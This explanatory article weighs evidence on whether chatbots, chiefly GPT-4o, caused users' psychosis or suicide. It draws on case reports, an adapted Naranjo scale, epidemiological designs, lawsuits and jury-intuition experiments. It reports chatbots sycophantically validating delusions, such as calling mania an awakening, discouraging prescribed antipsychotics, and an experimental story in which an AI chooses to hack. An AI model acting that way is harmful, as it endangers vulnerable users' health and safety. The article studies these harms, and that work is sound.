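Three published cases show how hard this is to judge. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. She was taking a prescribed stimulant and had a 36-hour sleep deficit when she first used GPT-4o. During another sleepless night, she pressed it to find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned that it could never replace him, but it also told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in hospital with delusions that she could communicate with her brother.

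*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He then slept for about five hours in six nights while talking intensively to GPT-4o, which described his mania as an awakening.

The third patient was a 13-year-old girl. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that her parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. They had found thousands of messages on her phone, including replies from an unnamed chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers.

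| | Ms. A | Man in his 30s | Girl of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the chats began | After she had lost sleep | After he had taken the drugs | Three months before hospital |
| Other possible causes | Stimulant, lost sleep, mood disorder | Four drugs, lost sleep, bereavement, debt | Likely virus, energy drinks, lost sleep, family history |
| What changed before recovery | Antipsychotic, no stimulant | Antipsychotic, sleep, no drugs, no ChatGPT | Antipsychotic, sedatives, phone confiscated |
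| Final diagnosis | Unspecified psychosis | Drug-induced mania with psychosis | Bipolar disorder |

The order of events most strongly supports the chatbot as a cause in the girl's case, because she began chatting long before the week of acute symptoms. But she already had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, and a slow change in mood could have increased her use over those three months. Her later diagnosis also makes it plausible that the chatbot brought forward an episode that would have happened anyway.

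Some apparent rival causes may be part of the chatbot's effect. The girl recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to it. If the chatbot kept her awake and lost sleep helped trigger the mania, the insomnia was a mediator, and listing it only as an alternative explanation would understate the chatbot's role. If early mania kept her awake and she turned to the chatbot to pass the time, the insomnia is a rival explanation.

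The answer can also differ between harms in the same case. Shah and Morrin consider drugs the more likely cause of the man's illness and call any contribution by the chatbot speculative. But GPT-4o discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused it. The evidence that ChatGPT delayed his treatment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made him ill. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a similar case, in which the patient was already delusional before his heavy chatbot use, so the chatbot can't explain the onset. It did encourage him to skip doses, and he improved after switching to a long-acting injection. But his chatbot use fell over the same period, so the injection may not be the only reason he improved.

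A transcript can also support the defence. GPT-4o told the man to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. He reported that a different language model, given the same prompt, suggested seeing a doctor. This informal replay suggests that a different model might have served him better, but it used only one prompt, and nobody knows whether he would have taken that advice.

### What drug-safety scales can add

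Doctors face the same problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many use the Naranjo scale, a list of ten questions that researchers in Canada published in 1981. An unknown answer scores zero. A total of 9 or more classes the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and zero or less as "doubtful".

| Question | Yes | No | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
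| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 | 0 | Studies of the same model |
| Did the harm follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Dates of chats and first symptoms |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | Stopping use |
| Did it return after restarting? | +2 | −1 | Resuming the same model |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Drugs, lost sleep, earlier illness |
| Did a placebo bring it back? | −1 | +1 | None |
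| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | None |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Hours of use |
| Had a similar drug done this before? | +1 | 0 | Episodes with other chatbots |
| Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 | 0 | Medical examination |

The questions about timing, stopping, restarting and other possible causes are the easiest to apply to AI models. The question about dose is harder to apply because symptoms can increase a person's hours of use, whereas a patient on a fixed prescription takes the same dose however they feel.

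The scale can't separate ChatGPT from the stimulant as a cause of Ms. A's delusions, because her use of both stopped and restarted together. Her case otherwise seems to offer unusually good evidence, since the delusions went away and came back. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She resumed using ChatGPT and, three months later, lost sleep while travelling and became delusional again. ChatGPT gains points because her delusions followed its use, faded after she stopped, returned after she resumed, and were confirmed by objective evidence, counting her hospital examinations. It loses a point for rival causes, which leaves a total of 5 and makes it a "probable" cause. The stimulant scores 6, because it also stopped and restarted and doctors already know that stimulants can cause psychosis.

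The score for GPT-4o itself is two points lower, at 3 ("possible"), because Ms. A never restarted that model. ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5 before the relapse, and she found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Judging by the chat logs, Pierre and colleagues think ChatGPT helped form her first delusions. But they note that the second set arose largely without its encouragement, which supports the view that the chatbot's role may have been coincidental.

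### Comparing a person's own weeks

Researchers can look for a pattern across many such patients by comparing each one with themselves. In a case-crossover study, they compare a person's chatbot use in the week before a breakdown with their use in an earlier, ordinary week. Traits that stay the same, such as family history, cannot explain a difference between the two weeks. The estimated odds ratio is

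people with heavy use only in the week before ÷ people with heavy use only in the earlier week

Early symptoms can badly bias this design's results. Suppose a chatbot is harmless, and 20 of 100 people who later have breakdowns use it heavily in an ordinary week. In the week before their breakdowns, insomnia raises that number to 50. If heavy use in one week is unrelated to heavy use in the other, 40 people will be heavy users only in the week before and 10 only in the earlier week. The odds ratio is 4, which would give a 75% probability of causation even though the chatbot harmed nobody.

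Researchers can reduce this error by counting back from the first symptom instead of the hospital admission, though families often recognise the first symptom only in hindsight. They can also study changes that the person's symptoms did not cause, such as a company's switch to a new default model. But if everyone switches on the same day, the comparison again includes the effects of anything else that changed that week.

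A related design, the self-controlled case series, compares the rate of harm in a person's exposed and unexposed periods, including periods after the event. It suits episodes that can recur, but its standard form does not suit suicide. Both designs work best for short-lived effects. If harm builds up over months, the "ordinary" week may already have contributed to it. Both designs still produce an average ratio, which someone then has to apply to an individual.

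### What the courts have to decide

California courts generally ask whether a defective product was a substantial factor in the harm. The product doesn't have to be the only cause, and a company can be liable for making an existing illness worse. This matters in cases like the one reported in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026), where the plaintiff has bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

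In the Raine case, the two sides dispute whether ChatGPT caused a teenager's suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions by their son. They call his death the predictable result of design choices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it.

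All of these claims could be true. If he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, it did not create them, but he might still not have died that April without it. The counts also don't show what he would have done if the chatbot had replied differently. The content and timing of particular exchanges would be better evidence.

#### One model or chatbots in general

Many of the suits against OpenAI began as claims about one model. A judge grouped twelve of them in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says they share the question of whether GPT-4o is a defective product. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to group the first eight, they said that all eight involved the same version of GPT-4o and alleged harm in connection with it in or after April 2025.

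The last point is doubtful, because Raine died before OpenAI released its sycophantic update. The plaintiffs also blame memory, human-like mannerisms, prompts to keep talking and round-the-clock availability. The complaint about availability would apply equally to GPT-4o's rivals, since every major chatbot is always available.

Later suits extend beyond GPT-4o. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* covers the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued in October 2026. The states criticise the sycophancy of some OpenAI models but mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, a charge that depends less on proving what caused any one person's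 illness.

The type of claim determines the comparator. One way to prove a design defect in California is to weigh the design's risks against its benefits, including whether a safer design was feasible. An earlier or later model that handled the same conversation better could help show that a safer design was feasible. In a claim that OpenAI failed to warn people, the comparator is the same chatbot with a warning, so a replay test comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 would be of little use. The family must argue that a warning would have changed what happened. Habib's father says that his son would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of a risk, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

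#### Rulings and settlements so far

In the first major test, Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the design of its app, including its human-like characters, rather than over one version of its model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

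By December 2026 the coordinated group in California had grown to 33 suits. The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability. A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers a ruling that let the case continue. The ruling addressed overlap with the state cases, not causation.

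In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has also argued that it could not have foreseen the harm (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A court could accept this defence even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT. No court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused a user's psychosis or suicide.

### How lay people divide causation

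If these cases reach juries, the verdicts will depend partly on ordinary intuitions about causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on these intuitions with nearly 700 people in Britain and the US. Participants read short stories in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each one's causal role from 0 to 100.

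When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants rated the AI 80 and the user 42. When the user told the AI to hack, they rated the AI 62 and the user 82. Yet in the second story, participants thought the theft would have been about equally unlikely without the AI as without the user. Their ratings therefore didn't depend only on whether the harm would have happened anyway. Participants may also have considered who freely chose the harmful act.

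In another experiment, the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants gave the developer a large causal role and the user a smaller one than before, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They also gave the user a smaller causal role when the AI was described as two parts, a language model and a tool that acted on the model's instructions. In the story where the AI chose to hack, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25.

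These results suggest that how a lawyer describes events could matter a great deal. A family can emphasise what ChatGPT volunteered, while OpenAI can emphasise what the user asked for or already intended. Having OpenAI as a defendant may also lead jurors to give less weight to the user's own part. But the experiments used stories about theft that stated plainly what each party had done. In a suicide case, jurors would have to settle disputed facts about someone who can no longer explain what the chatbot's words meant to them.
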